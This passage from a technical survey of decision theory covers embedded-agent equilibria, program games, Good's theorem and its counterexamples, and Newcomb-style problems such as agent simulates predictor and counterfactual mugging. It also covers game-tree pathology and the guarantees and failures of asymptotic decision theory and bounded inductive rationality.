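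Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents converge approximately to what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, if the true universe is among the agents' hypotheses. In this equilibrium, each agent does what is best according to its beliefs, including those about how its behaviour is connected to that of others. These beliefs can be wrong about actions that nobody takes, so the theorem alone doesn't rule out a bad outcome.

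The agents also start out inclined to expect similarity, because they give simpler universes a higher initial probability, and a universe with two similar agents takes less information to describe than one with two unrelated agents. To ensure that the true universe is among the hypotheses, the construction uses reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs with access to the same devices. It is therefore an idealized model, which shows how cooperation between similar agents could be rational but not how an agent with limited computing time could achieve it.

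### Whether the players imagine the same game

Players in an ordinary repeated game share a history, but players who only imagine their earlier rounds may each imagine different ones. A comment on Demski's post illustrates this difficulty using Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver will rescue a man from the desert only if she can read in his face that he will pay her afterwards. Suppose she has just caught him lying. Repeating the promise won't help, because he is the same person who lied a moment ago. He has to show that he has thought through what happens to hitchhikers who don't pay, and has learned from it. If he and the driver had imagined the same series of cases, he could prove this by mentioning a detail from it. But nothing guarantees that they imagined the same series, and they may not even have an incentive to do so.

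In the program games, two copies of Oesterheld's program can cooperate even if they use different values of ε, and so can two FairBots that search for proofs of different lengths. But the players need compatible assumptions about how the imagined game begins. When FairBot meets RaifBot, everything counts as provable in round 1, so FairBot cooperates and RaifBot defects. In round 2, RaifBot's cooperation is no longer provable, because it defected in round 1, so FairBot defects. FairBot's defection is no longer provable either, because it cooperated in round 1, so RaifBot cooperates. Neither changes its move again, so FairBot gets 5 and RaifBot gets 0, although RaifBot would have defected against a program that plainly always defects.

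*In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* raises a more basic objection to the idea of earlier and later rounds. Two decisions can be independent, or one can depend on the other. But when programs read each other's code, each decision can depend on the other, so information flows in a loop and neither decision comes first. Some of these loops are stable. If both FairBots cooperate, for example, each has correctly predicted the other. Other loops are unstable. If a program outputs 0 if and only if it outputs 1, no prediction of its output can be right.

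The exact models suggest that one can often unroll a loop into a sequence, but a program must then sometimes act before it knows what the other will do. Oesterheld's program stops the regress by sometimes cooperating without looking, and Kosoy's displays a move before it knows the other's. Demski makes a similar point about logical inductors. A predictor that acts before an agent has finished thinking must accept some chance of error, so the agent's final move always adds a little information. The error can be small when the loop is stable, but unrolling an unstable loop doesn't make it predictable. If two programs cooperate with probability ε and otherwise do the opposite of what they see in simulation, each cooperates with probability 1/(2 − ε). This is about 53% when ε is 10%, and it approaches 50% as ε approaches zero.

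## When does more thinking make a decision worse?

Thinking takes time, and an agent that thinks for too long may miss its chance to act. Even if extra thinking used no time or other resources, an agent could lose nearly everything by working out one more fact when others predict what it will do. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under certain assumptions, an agent can never expect to lose by such thinking. *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey, 1990), a note published sixty years after Ramsey's death, gives his own proof. The theorem's assumptions can fail when others predict the agent's actions.

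### Good's theorem

Suppose an agent must choose one of several acts and can first learn the answer to a question at no cost. Let P(e) be the probability it gives to answer e, and let EU(a | e) be the expected utility of act a if the answer is e. If the agent chooses now, it must pick a single act for all the answers. If it learns the answer first, it can pick the best act for each one. According to the theorem, the second way is at least as good:

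sum over e of [P(e) × max over a of EU(a | e)] ≥ max over a of [sum over e of P(e) × EU(a | e)]

To prove this, let a* be the act the agent would choose without learning the answer. For each answer, the best act does at least as well as a*, since a* is one of the acts available. Multiplying by P(e) and adding up over the answers gives the inequality. Learning is strictly better if some possible answer makes another act better than a*. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, compare the agent to a government that wants to maximize total income. Choosing the best tax system for each state separately raises at least as much as imposing one system on the whole country.

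Suppose a bet pays $10,000 if a certain digit of pi is odd and costs $100 if it is even. An agent that can't work out the digit treats odd and even as equally likely, so it accepts and expects to gain $4,950. An agent that can work it out first will accept only if the digit is odd, so before calculating it expects to gain $5,000, which makes the calculation worth $50.

Good wrote his proof with observations in mind. For it to cover calculations too, the agent's present probabilities must equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have after calculating. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors approximately satisfy this condition in the long run.

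The harms that more thinking can do differ in which of the theorem's assumptions fails.

| Assumption | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| The agent doesn't care what it knows, only what its acts lead to | A plot summary spoils a crime novel |
| It learns exactly which answer is true, and draws the right conclusions | It sees a clock hand only roughly, or trusts a rough calculation too much |
| It maximizes expected utility | It values certainty for its own sake |
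| The payoffs don't depend on whether it is informed, or on what it would do if it were | A predictor foresees what it will do once informed |

Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader who prefers a crime novel to a biography because she enjoys suspense. If she first finds out who the villain is, she will prefer the biography, but she will enjoy it less than she would have enjoyed the novel without knowing.

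Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock with a single hand, which points in one of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. At a glance, an observer can tell the direction only to within one place. If the hand points to 53, she learns only that it points to 52, 53 or 54, and two of those are even. Someone offers her two tickets at 60 cents each, one that pays $1 if the number is odd and one that pays $1 if it is even. Before looking, she thinks each is worth 50 cents and buys neither. After looking, she thinks "even" has a probability of two thirds, buys that ticket and loses 60 cents. If the number is even, she buys the "odd" ticket and also loses 60 cents. Ahmed and Salow accept that the example is controversial. It requires that she can't tell exactly what she learned from her glance. Otherwise, she could work out that the hand points to 53, since only that position leaves those three possibilities.

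Their other example concerns people who value certainty. Many would take $1 million for sure over a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But many of the same people would take a 10% chance of $5 million over an 11% chance of $1 million. Suppose a draw from 100 numbered tickets settles both choices, and on tickets 12 to 100 the two options in each choice pay the same. If someone with these preferences learns that the ticket is one of the first 11, both choices become $1 million for sure against a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. He can't then keep both of his original preferences, so in at least one of the choices he would rather not find out. Expected utility theory rules out this pair of preferences, but Ahmed and Salow doubt that it is obviously right to do so.

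They propose a weaker principle that holds in both examples. An agent should make its act depend on the answer to a question whenever it can do so without giving anything up. The agent doesn't have to learn the answer. For example, a gambler could program a computer to bet on heads if a coin is made of one metal and on tails if it is made of another, and never find out which metal it is. Having these extra plans can't make the best available plan worse, because the agent can still choose to do the same thing whatever the answer is. Learning the answer can be harmful because an agent that knows it may no longer be willing to carry out the best plan.

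### When the payoff depends on a prediction

In an example from Schwarz, a psychologist works out which of two boxes a man would take if he had no evidence in favour of either, and puts $1 in that box. A friend who saw this slips the man a note naming the box with the money, but the note has a 10% chance of being wrong. The man is certain to get the dollar if he ignores the note, but if he reads it he will follow it, and can then expect only 90 cents on average.

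Information about something other than the boxes can also make the choice worse. In another of Schwarz's examples, a chooser can look out of the window to check for rain before she takes a box. If a reliable predictor expected her to look, it put $1 in a black box. Otherwise it put $2 in a white box. The chooser thinks each prediction equally likely. If she doesn't look, she takes the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If she looks, she becomes confident that the predictor expected it and takes the black box, which by her earlier estimate is worth only 50 cents. Schwarz assumes in both examples that the chooser follows causal decision theory.

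Evidential decision theory has its own counterexample, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing. After looking, the agent gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes, whatever it saw, so it takes both. A predictor that foresees this leaves the opaque box empty. An agent that uses the conditional rule would therefore take one box without looking. But an agent with enough computing power may find out what is in the box just by thinking about the problem.

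### Agent simulates predictor

Gary Drescher proposed this version of Newcomb's problem in April 2010, and Vladimir Slepnev presented it the following year in *Example decision theory problem*. The predictor relies on a general understanding of how the agent reasons and how much it can compute, without running the agent's program. The agent uses updateless decision theory and can simulate the predictor completely.

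Drescher reasons that once the agent has run the simulation, it gives the actual prediction a probability of 1. Conditioning on anything, including its own choice, leaves that probability at 1. The agent therefore treats the contents of the opaque box as fixed and takes both boxes for the extra $1,000. The predictor can follow this reasoning without simulating anything, so it predicts that the agent will take both boxes and leaves the opaque one empty. The agent gets only $1,000, even though its belief about the prediction is correct. A program that always took one box without thinking would have received $1,000,000.

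In Slepnev's formal model, the agent has more computing time than the predictor but weaker axioms. The agent can search every proof in Peano arithmetic. The predictor searches only proofs up to a certain length, but it uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which imply that Peano arithmetic never proves anything false. If the predictor finds a proof that the agent takes one box, it fills the opaque box. Otherwise it leaves the box empty. The agent looks for a proof that one of its actions yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and takes the first action for which it finds such a proof.

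1. The predictor's search is finite, so Peano arithmetic can prove how it ends by tracing every step.
2. If the opaque box is full, the agent proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, and takes both.
3. If the opaque box is empty, the agent proves that taking both yields $1,000. It finds no proof that an action yields more, because it would take that action and the proof would turn out to be false. So it again takes both.
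4. This argument is short, and ZFC is strong enough to carry it out. The predictor therefore proves that the agent takes both boxes.
5. The predictor leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

The outcome changes if the agent and predictor swap abilities. The agent now uses ZFC but searches only proofs up to a certain length, while the predictor searches every proof in Peano arithmetic. The agent can't trace the predictor's search, but it can prove that the prediction will be correct. It finds no proof that any action yields $1,001,000, then finds a proof that taking one box yields $1,000,000, so it takes one box and gets the money. *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles* develops an idea of Jessica Taylor's to show that the failure also occurs with a different balance between axioms and computing power.

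The agent that takes both boxes proves that it would get nothing by taking one box, and it can't prove that it would get $1,000,000. It also can't prove from its axioms that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so it has no proof that the predictor is reliable, and perhaps it shouldn't count on being rewarded for taking one box. But this would only justify uncertainty about what one box yields, not the conclusion that it yields nothing.

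A commenter on Slepnev's post objects that the problem doesn't specify what the predictor does if it finds no proof either way. In the model above, the predictor then leaves the box empty, and the agent still takes both boxes.

### Is the problem fair?

No decision procedure can do well on every problem, because a problem could punish every agent that doesn't choose alphabetically. Supporters of functional decision theory, a close relative of updateless decision theory, propose that a problem is fair if the payoff depends only on what the agent decides, not how. They argue that Newcomb's problem passes this test. *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem?* suggests that Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem fails it, because the predictor can reliably predict only agents below a certain level of complexity.

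One participant in the discussion describes three classes of problems that are fair to updateless agents: one-player games, programs with access to a hypothetical device that determines whether any given program halts, and formulas in provability logic. Drescher's problem doesn't fit any of these, and the participant has found no fair class made up of ordinary programs.

Slepnev's predictor responds to the agent it faces. It would easily prove that a program that always takes one box does so, and would fill the box. A program that always leaves the box empty is not a predictor, even if its programmer added a comment that it knows the agent will take both. No agent could get anything from that box, so losing to the program would not show that an agent decides badly.

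Another participant makes the problem look fair by placing it in a long series. The predictor is a logical inductor, and by each round both it and the agent have enough computing power to know what happened in all the earlier rounds. If the agent follows a certain policy, the predictor eventually learns it, whatever the agent's source code looks like. The payoff then depends only on the policy, as the test requires. This seems a good answer to the complaint about complexity, at least for agents that face many such rounds, but the complaint still applies to a single round with a predictor of limited skill.

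Others in the discussion care less about fairness. If one procedure did well on problems like this one and another did well on the rest, a third could identify which kind it faced and use the right one. The best procedure would then do well on both kinds, so there would be no reason to set Drescher's problem aside. But identifying the kind of problem also takes thought, and the agent might learn the prediction in the process.

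### Counterfactual mugging with a logical coin

The harmful calculation in agent simulates predictor reveals a prediction of the agent's choice, but in counterfactual mugging the agent can lose by calculating something unrelated to its own behaviour. *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* replaces the coin toss with the 10,000th digit of pi. The predictor still asks for $100 if the digit is even, and pays $10,000 if the digit is odd and the agent would have paid if it were even.

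Before it knows the digit, the agent expects to earn $4,950 from a policy of paying, as in the ordinary bet on a digit. If it first calculates that the digit is even, it sees only a request for $100 and refuses. The predictor foresees this and pays nothing when the digit is odd. Calculating first therefore lowers the agent's expected payoff from $4,950 to zero. In the ordinary bet, the same calculation would have raised it by $50, because the bookmaker pays out on an odd digit regardless of what the agent would have done if the digit were even.

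*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argues that an agent willing to bet on digits of pi should also want to pay in counterfactual mugging. Suppose an AI has to write a program that will face the problem in its place. The AI can't calculate the relevant digit, but the program will be able to, and the AI will receive whatever the program earns. Deciding whether the program should pay if asked is the same as deciding whether to take a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. If the AI would take that bet, it should write a program that pays even after calculating that the digit is even. An AI that would itself refuse to pay after that calculation therefore wants the program to decide differently than it would.

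A comment on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* objects that the problem may not be well defined. If the digit is odd, the predictor has to determine what the agent would have done after verifying that it was even, but an agent that checks correctly can't verify something false. One could ask what the agent would do if its check malfunctioned, but then the agent might have grounds to doubt its own reasoning.

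The objection doesn't apply if the agent relies on being told the digit. The predictor can then run the agent's program with the message "the digit is even" and see what it does, whether or not the message is true. If the agent calculates the digit itself, the predictor has to work out what the agent would do if a false statement about arithmetic were true. This may still be possible when the statement is hard to refute, because the proof of what the agent would do if the digit were even may be much shorter than the proof that the digit is odd. But it makes little sense to ask what the agent would do if 1 equalled 0. The argument for paying is therefore clearest when the agent commits itself before it calculates, and it works only if there is a definite answer to what the agent would have done.

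### Knowing a secret

In counterfactual mugging, the predictor already knows the digit. Garrabrant describes a related problem in which only the agent knows the crucial fact, a random bit equally likely to be 0 or 1. The predictor is much more powerful than the agent in every other way. The agent takes either 5 or 10. If the bit is 1, it also gets a large reward, provided the predictor expects that it would have taken 5 if the bit had been 0. With a reward of 100, the payoffs are as follows.

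| What the agent does | Payoff if the bit is 0 | Payoff if the bit is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes 10 whatever the bit | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Takes 5 whatever the bit | 5 | 105 | 55 |
| Takes 5 if the bit is 0 and 10 if it is 1 | 5 | 110 | 57.5 |

An agent that doesn't know the bit has to act the same way in both cases. It does best by taking 5, for an average of 55. If it learns the bit before choosing, its average falls to 10. When the bit is 0, no reward is available, so it takes 10. When the bit is 1, the reward depends on what it would have done if the bit had been 0, which it can no longer influence, so it takes 10 again. Knowing the bit could still help, because the best policy, which averages 57.5, requires it. The agent does worse because, when the bit is 0, it won't give up 5 to benefit a case that it knows hasn't occurred.

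In Garrabrant's version of Newcomb's problem, the agent went wrong because the predictor couldn't tell when the agent would explore. In this problem, he lets the predictor know exactly what the agent would do with either value of the bit, but the agent still takes 10 almost every time.

Garrabrant admits that the problem looks contrived but thinks similar situations are common. Someone who refuses to answer questions only when she has something to hide gives herself away by refusing. She may therefore refuse even when she has nothing to hide, and accept seeming rude, so that a refusal reveals nothing when she does have something to hide.

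His other comparison is with poker. Suppose the pot holds $10, and a player who is equally likely to have a winning or a losing hand can either bet $10 or give up. If she bets only when she has a winning hand, her opponent learns to fold, and she wins $10 half the time, for an average of $5. If she also bets on half of her losing hands, a third of her bets are bluffs, and she averages $7.50 whether her opponent folds or calls. If he folds, she wins $10 in three quarters of all hands. If he calls, she wins $20 with each winning hand and loses $10 with each bluff. A player who considered only how to avoid losing money on a losing hand might never bluff, and so would win less with her good hands.

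Garrabrant sees the hidden bit mainly as a problem of reflective stability. An agent is reflectively stable if it wouldn't want to replace its own way of deciding. An agent that doesn't yet know the bit, but knows it will take 10 either way, would like to bind itself to take 5 if the bit is 0. A Bayesian agent could do this by being updateless. A logical inductor has no original probabilities to go back to, and Garrabrant knew of no way to combine updatelessness with logical uncertainty.

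### Chicken against an opponent who expects to be foreseen

In Chicken, an agent can lose by foreseeing its opponent's move, even if the opponent can't predict the agent in detail. An opponent that knows only how well the agent predicts can go straight, confident that the agent will foresee this and swerve. The agent then gets −1 and the opponent gets 1, whereas both average −0.1 in the equilibrium where neither can foresee the other's move.

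Foresight is valuable if the opponent doesn't know about it. Against a driver who goes straight 10% of the time, an agent that secretly foresees each move can swerve in those games and go straight in the other 90%, for an average payoff of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8. Good's theorem implies that prediction helps as long as the opponent's behaviour stays the same. Once the opponent knows about the agent's foresight, the agent's payoff falls to −1.

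A bargaining game in the discussion of fairness has the same structure. A human and an agent that can simulate her each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives that many dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The human has heard that the agent is a powerful predictor, so she writes 9, expecting it to predict this and write 1. It does, and gets $1. One participant was dissatisfied that an agent could lose by becoming better at predicting. Another replied that this is just what happens when dealing with other agents, and that in some games a player who becomes too capable gives the others a reason to eliminate it.

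Computing power isn't harmful in itself, however, and it would be odd if agents had to compete to be less intelligent. If an agent could foresee every move but was known to write 5 regardless, the human would have no reason to write 9. The agent in the game does badly because it adapts its number to hers, and she chooses hers based only on the fact that it will adapt.

Extra computing power can also hurt both players. Suppose two players play the Prisoner's Dilemma for exactly 100 rounds, using machines with a limited number of states. Abraham Neyman introduced this approach. A machine that follows Grim Trigger needs only two states, because it only has to track whether the other player has ever defected. A machine that cooperates with it for 99 rounds and defects in the last needs at least 100 states, because it has to count the rounds. If both players know that neither machine has more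 than 99 states, both can use Grim Trigger and earn 300 each. Defecting in round 99 gains nothing, since earning 5 and then 1 is no better than earning 3 twice, and defecting earlier is worse. If both machines had enough states to count to 100, each player would be tempted to defect in the last round, and cooperation could unravel from there back to the first.

### Game-tree pathology

Thinking further ahead can also make a game-playing program choose worse moves even when nobody is predicting it. Donald Beal and Dana Nau independently discovered this around 1980, and Nau called it pathology. Programs for games like chess usually search a set number of moves ahead, estimate how good each resulting position is, and work backwards, assuming that each player will choose the best move. Programmers had assumed that deeper searches lead to better choices.

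A simple model of a two-player game shows how looking further ahead can lead to worse decisions. Every position offers two moves and is either won or lost for the player whose turn it is. It is won if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position. The outcomes at the end of the game are independent of one another, and 38.2% of them are losses for the player to move. The same proportion holds at every earlier stage, because a position is lost only if both moves leave the opponent in a won position, and 0.618² = 0.382. The program's estimates of whether positions are won or lost are wrong 10% of the time at every depth, and the errors are independent of one another.

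Let x be the probability that the program misjudges a won position, and y the probability that it misjudges a lost one. Both start at 0.1. If the program searches one move deeper, they become

new x = 0.76 × y × (1 − x) + 0.24 × y²

new y = 2x − x²

The second equation holds because a lost position looks won if the program misjudges either of the two positions it leads to. In the first equation, 0.76 is the proportion of won positions with only one winning move. The program mistakes such a position for a lost one if it misjudges the position after the winning move and correctly judges the position after the other move. If both moves win, it makes this mistake only if it misjudges both resulting positions.

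Suppose the program has to choose between a winning move and a losing one, and picks at random if they look equally good. Its chance of choosing the losing move is (x + y)/2.

| Further moves searched after each option | Chance of choosing the losing move |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 4 | 19% |
| 6 | 25% |

With a deep enough search, the program does no better than tossing a coin, unless the search reaches the end of the game.

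This happens only because positions reached from the same point are unrelated in the model. In chess, a single move changes little of the board, and a player who is a rook ahead will usually still be a rook ahead after any sensible reply. Suppose, at the other extreme, that all positions at the same depth below each of the two options have the same outcome. The program then misjudges a won position only if it misjudges both of the positions that follow. Its chance of choosing the losing move falls from 10% to 2.8% if it looks two moves further ahead, and to 0.3% if it looks four. In Nau's comparison of two kinds of artificial game, deeper search made play worse when the final outcomes were independent, but not when each outcome was the sum of random steps along the path to it, which made neighbouring outcomes similar.

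Real games have other features that prevent pathology. Estimates usually become more accurate as the end approaches. In the model with independent outcomes, an improvement of about 19% per move would be enough to cancel the growth of small errors. A deeper search also reaches more positions where the game has ended, such as checkmates, which the program can score without error.

Pathology doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because the program draws the wrong conclusions from its search by treating rough estimates as facts. A program that kept its shallow estimates and weighted the deeper ones according to their accuracy could not expect further search to make its decisions worse. It could measure that accuracy on endings simple enough to search completely, as Demski suggested for chess. Weighting estimates better would not help in agent simulates predictor, where the agent's conclusion about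 the opaque box is already correct.

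## Which learning rules come with guarantees?

Researchers have tried to prove that an agent with limited computing power will learn to decide well if it follows either of two rules. The first, asymptotic decision theory, dates from late 2016. An agent that follows it takes one box in agent simulates predictor, the version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can work out the prediction, but the theory's main optimality theorem turned out to be false. The second rule, bounded inductive rationality, has theorems that are correct but guarantee less.

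### Asymptotic decision theory

An embedder is a model of the environment into which one can plug a strategy. It takes a strategy as input and returns a payoff between 0 and 1, which may be partly random. An agent using asymptotic decision theory has a finite list of embedders, a finite list of strategies and a logical inductor. As *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* describes it, the agent goes through three steps in every round:

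1. It tests each embedder by plugging in its own program. If the expected result differs from the payoff it really expects by more than a small tolerance, it discards the embedder for that round. The tolerance shrinks towards zero over time.
2. For each remaining embedder, it finds the strategy with the highest expected payoff.
3. It chooses the embedder whose best strategy has the highest expected payoff, and follows that strategy.

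If M(s) is the payoff that embedder M returns for strategy s, U is the real payoff and E_t is the inductor's expectation in round t, an embedder passes the test in step 1 when

|E_t[M(the agent itself)] − E_t[U]| < δ_t

The choice in step 3 is optimistic, but if an embedder forecasts more than the agent actually gets, the two expectations separate and the embedder fails the test. The true embedder eventually passes, because if the inductor kept pricing its forecast above or below the real payoff, a trader could make money by buying the cheaper one and selling the more expensive one. This argument requires someone to publish the real payoff, or a narrow range around it, after every round.

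The agent doesn't need to explore, because an embedder returns a payoff for every strategy, including those the agent isn't using. In the five-and-ten problem, a false belief about the $10 survived because nobody lost money on bets about an action the agent never took. With an embedder, the inductor can settle bets about what "always take the $10" would earn even while the agent takes the $5.

This is also why the agent takes one box in the "agent simulates predictor" problem. Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box with $1,000,000 times the probability it gives to the agent taking only that box. The true embedder uses the strategy both as the agent's choice and as what the predictor predicts. It returns $1,000,000 for "always take one box" and $1,000 for "always take both", so the agent takes one. An exploring agent would instead compare the two actions with the prediction held fixed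 and find that taking both earns $1,000 more.

The result assumes that the agent learns to use the true embedder. A rival embedder that changes only the agent's choice, and leaves the prediction as it is for the real agent, would also pass the test, since both embedders return the same payoff for the agent's own program. If the agent takes one box with probability q, the rival forecasts $1,000,000 × q + $1,000 for taking both. That exceeds $1,000,000 only when q is above 99.9%, so the agent would settle near that figure, take both boxes about once in a thousand rounds, and still average about $999,000.

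In counterfactual mugging, however, the agent refuses to pay. Once the agent knows the digit is even, the true embedder returns a loss of $100 for "always pay" and zero for "never pay". Plugging in a different strategy changes what the predictor foresees but not the digit, and the $10,000 is available only if the digit is odd.

### Shocks and evil boxes

Optimism becomes dangerous if the list of embedders is infinite. Suppose a button always gives a painful shock. One embedder predicts that pressing it will always be pleasant, the next that it will hurt once and then be pleasant forever, the next that it will hurt twice first, and so on. However many shocks the agent has had, some embedder fits its experience and predicts that the next press will be pleasant, so the agent keeps pressing. A finite list prevents this, but the true environment may not be on it. One reader suggested penalizing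 complicated embedders, as some methods for choosing among infinitely many gambles do.

The theory also has the agent maximize the payoff of each round separately. It offers no natural way to plan a series of choices in which accepting a lower payoff early leads to higher payoffs later, and most real environments require such planning.

Its most serious failure is on an "evil" problem devised by a forum writer called drnickbone. A predictor works out which of two boxes an agent using a particular decision theory would take, and puts $1,000 in the other. One of the boxes is shiny, and the box itself is worth $10 to whoever takes it. An agent using that theory never gets the $1,000, but an agent using a different theory can work out that the first agent would take the shiny box, and collect $1,000 by taking the plain one.

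Suppose the target is an agent that applies step 2 to the true embedder. If the inductor assigned a high probability to the agent taking the shiny box, the plain box would look better, and if it assigned a high probability to the plain box, the shiny one would look better, so the agent's choice stays unpredictable. Let p be the share of rounds in which the agent takes the shiny box. The plain box then holds $1,000 × p on average, and the shiny one is worth $1,000 × (1 − p) + $10. These are equal when p is 50.5%. (The post gives 50.25%, apparently a slip.) "Always take the plain box" would earn $505 a round, but the agent averages about $5, because it earns $10 in about half the rounds and nothing in the rest. According to a theorem in the original paper, such an agent would do at least as well as every strategy on its list, but here it earns about a hundredth as much as one of them.

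One of the theory's inventors replied that nobody can build this problem for the original version. That version describes how the agent behaves as a certain tolerance shrinks to zero, and a computable environment can't contain an agent defined by a limit. But he agreed that the proof was wrong, because there is a simpler counterexample. An agent earns 1 if it makes the same move as an opponent whose probabilities always equal its own. Either of two constant strategies would match every time. The original rule mixes strategies that look equally good, so the agent and opponent each choose at random and match half the time, earning the agent 0.5 on average.

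In any case, the original theorem did not apply to most games one could define, even predicting a sequence of bits. It required that similar strategies receive similar payoffs, and that strategies and payoffs converge in the long run.

### What makes a problem fair

The evil problem passes the usual test of fairness, since anyone who takes a given box gets the same payoff. *Problematic Problems for TDT* discusses problems of this kind for timeless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory, and asks whether any clear standard would exclude them but keep Newcomb's problem. Defenders of taking both boxes already complain that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. The post also asks which kind of predictor an agent is more likely to meet, which might matter more than fairness to someone building an agent.

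Later work in provability logic made the difficulty precise. Every decision theory expressible in that logic does badly on some problem that passes the usual test, while a simple alternative does well on the same problem.

*Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* tries a different standard, which it calls regret-free. A problem is regret-free if an agent that picks the best strategy according to the true embedder would never expect to earn more by having optimized for a different, false embedder. The evil problem is not regret-free, because an agent that wrongly believed the plain box was always full would take it and earn $505. A modified version, in which the predictor targets whoever is choosing, is regret-free. No agent can earn more than $10 in that version, and the targeted theory no longer looks worse than the others.

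According to the post, this standard is unsuitable for general use because it protects one kind of agent from being singled out but still permits problems that single out others. If each agent applied the standard to itself, a simple agent could call reasonable games unfair. The optimality theorem needed a definition that excludes contrived punishments without favouring the theory under test, and none of the definitions here does that.

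### Does it crash into itself in Chicken?

The theory's developers set it aside for a while because they thought it would do badly in Chicken against a copy of itself. *Where does ADT Go Wrong?* argues this using three embedders. In the table, going straight earns 1 if the other driver swerves and 0 if both go straight, and swerving always earns 0.8.

| Embedder | Opponent of the plugged-in strategy | Forecast for going straight | Forecast for swerving |
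|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | The same strategy | 0 | 0.8 |
| Spoofer | An agent that responds to the strategy | 1 | 0.8 |
| Delusion | The real opponent, who doesn't respond to it | The chance that the real opponent swerves | 0.8 |

According to the post, all three embedders pass the test, because plugging in the agent itself reproduces the real game. The optimistic choice is the spoofer, in which a driver who always goes straight scares the other into swerving. Both copies reason this way, each acting as if it moved first, so both go straight and crash. The post attributes the crash to the test, which checks an embedder's forecast for the agent's program when it should check the forecast for the strategy the agent ends up using.

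*Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* disputes the claim that the spoofer keeps passing. The opponent in the spoofer considers only how to respond to the plugged-in driver, whereas the real opponent considers all three embedders. If the agent settled on going straight, the spoofer would predict that the opponent swerves, but in reality the two would keep crashing. The spoofer would then fail the test, leaving two embedders that recommend swerving.

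In the discussion, the same inventor described a spoofer that does survive. It returns the crash payoff for the agent's own program, which matches reality, but returns 1 for a program that never swerves, even though both programs always go straight. The original theory excluded embedders that treat programs so differently when they behave identically. Whether the agent crashes in this way therefore depends on which embedders one allows.

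Even without a spoofer, the agent can sometimes crash. Suppose it has only the copy and delusion embedders, and a third strategy that swerves 90% of the time. If both drivers use this strategy, each earns 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81 on average, so the copy embedder recommends it. But if the agent always used the copy embedder, the opponent would swerve in 90% of games. The delusion embedder would then forecast 0.9 for going straight, and the agent would switch to that embedder. If the agent always used the delusion embedder, it would crash too often for going straight to look attractive.

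A stable outcome lies in between, with the agent using the copy embedder in 90% of games and the delusion embedder in 10%. The opponent then swerves in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of games, so both embedders forecast 0.81. But the two drivers run the same program and choose the same embedder each time, so they crash whenever they choose delusion. The agent earns 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, less than the 0.8 it could get by always swerving.

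### A proof under extra conditions

A month later, *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018) repaired the rule by making the test stricter. For each embedder, the agent must compare what the embedder returns for the recommended strategy with what it returns for the agent's own program, given that the agent has chosen this embedder. In the Chicken example, the delusion embedder returns 0.81 for going straight, but if the agent has chosen that embedder, so has its copy, and the result is 0. The agent multiplies the gap by its probability of choosing the embedder, which gives 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.081, and discards the embedder once the tolerance is below this figure.

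The multiplication is there because conditional prices are unreliable for choices the agent almost never makes. As in the five-and-ten problem, a rich trader could misprice such a choice forever. With the multiplication, a mispriced estimate can't disqualify an embedder that the agent almost never chooses.

Under four conditions, the post proves that the agent's average payoff eventually matches that of an agent that knows the true embedder and picks the best strategy for it:

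1. The inductor's forecasts of the real payoff become accurate on average.
2. So do its forecasts of what the best strategy would earn in the true embedder.
3. The true embedder passes the original test, in a strengthened form that also compares forecasts given each choice the agent might make.
4. The true embedder passes the new test.

Suppose the agent often chose an embedder that failed a test. Failing embedders score zero, so a trader could profit by betting that the agent won't choose them, and a logical inductor doesn't allow such profits to continue. So in the long run, nearly all the embedders the agent chooses pass. The agent chose them because they forecast at least as much as the true embedder does. Since the forecasts of passing embedders agree with what the agent gets, the agent gets at least as much as the true embedder forecasts.

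The fourth condition excludes the evil problem, where plugging in "take the plain box" returns $505 but the agent finds the box empty whenever it takes it. It also limits the proof to cases where the causal and conditional estimates of an action agree. According to the post, in the known small examples where the two disagree, some other embedder fits the facts equally well and makes them agree, but the post doesn't prove that one always exists.

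The list of embedders must still be finite. A growing list would need tolerances that shrink quickly enough to exclude bad new ones, yet slowly enough for the true embedder to keep passing. The author couldn't guarantee any particular speed for the true embedder and suspected it might be too slow to compute.

### Bounded inductive rationality

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) avoids forecasts of what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. In each round, the agent sees a finite set of options, chooses one and announces an estimate of the reward it will get. It then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory assigns no reward to the options the agent didn't choose.

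A hypothesis has the same form. In each round it recommends an option and promises a reward. The theorist fixes a class of hypotheses, usually all those that a computer can run within some time limit. An agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent for that class if it meets two requirements:

- **No overestimation.** The average of (estimate − reward) over the first T rounds eventually stays below any positive number, however small.
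- **Coverage.** For each hypothesis, one of two things is true. Either the hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in only finitely many rounds, or the agent has tested it and found it wanting. A test is a round in which the agent takes the recommended option. The hypothesis's record is the sum of (reward − promise) over its tests, and this must fall without limit, as measured in the rounds where the hypothesis promises more than the estimate.

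The agent can ignore a hypothesis that promises little. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects, the agent must test it infinitely often and may reject it only for failing to deliver what it promised.

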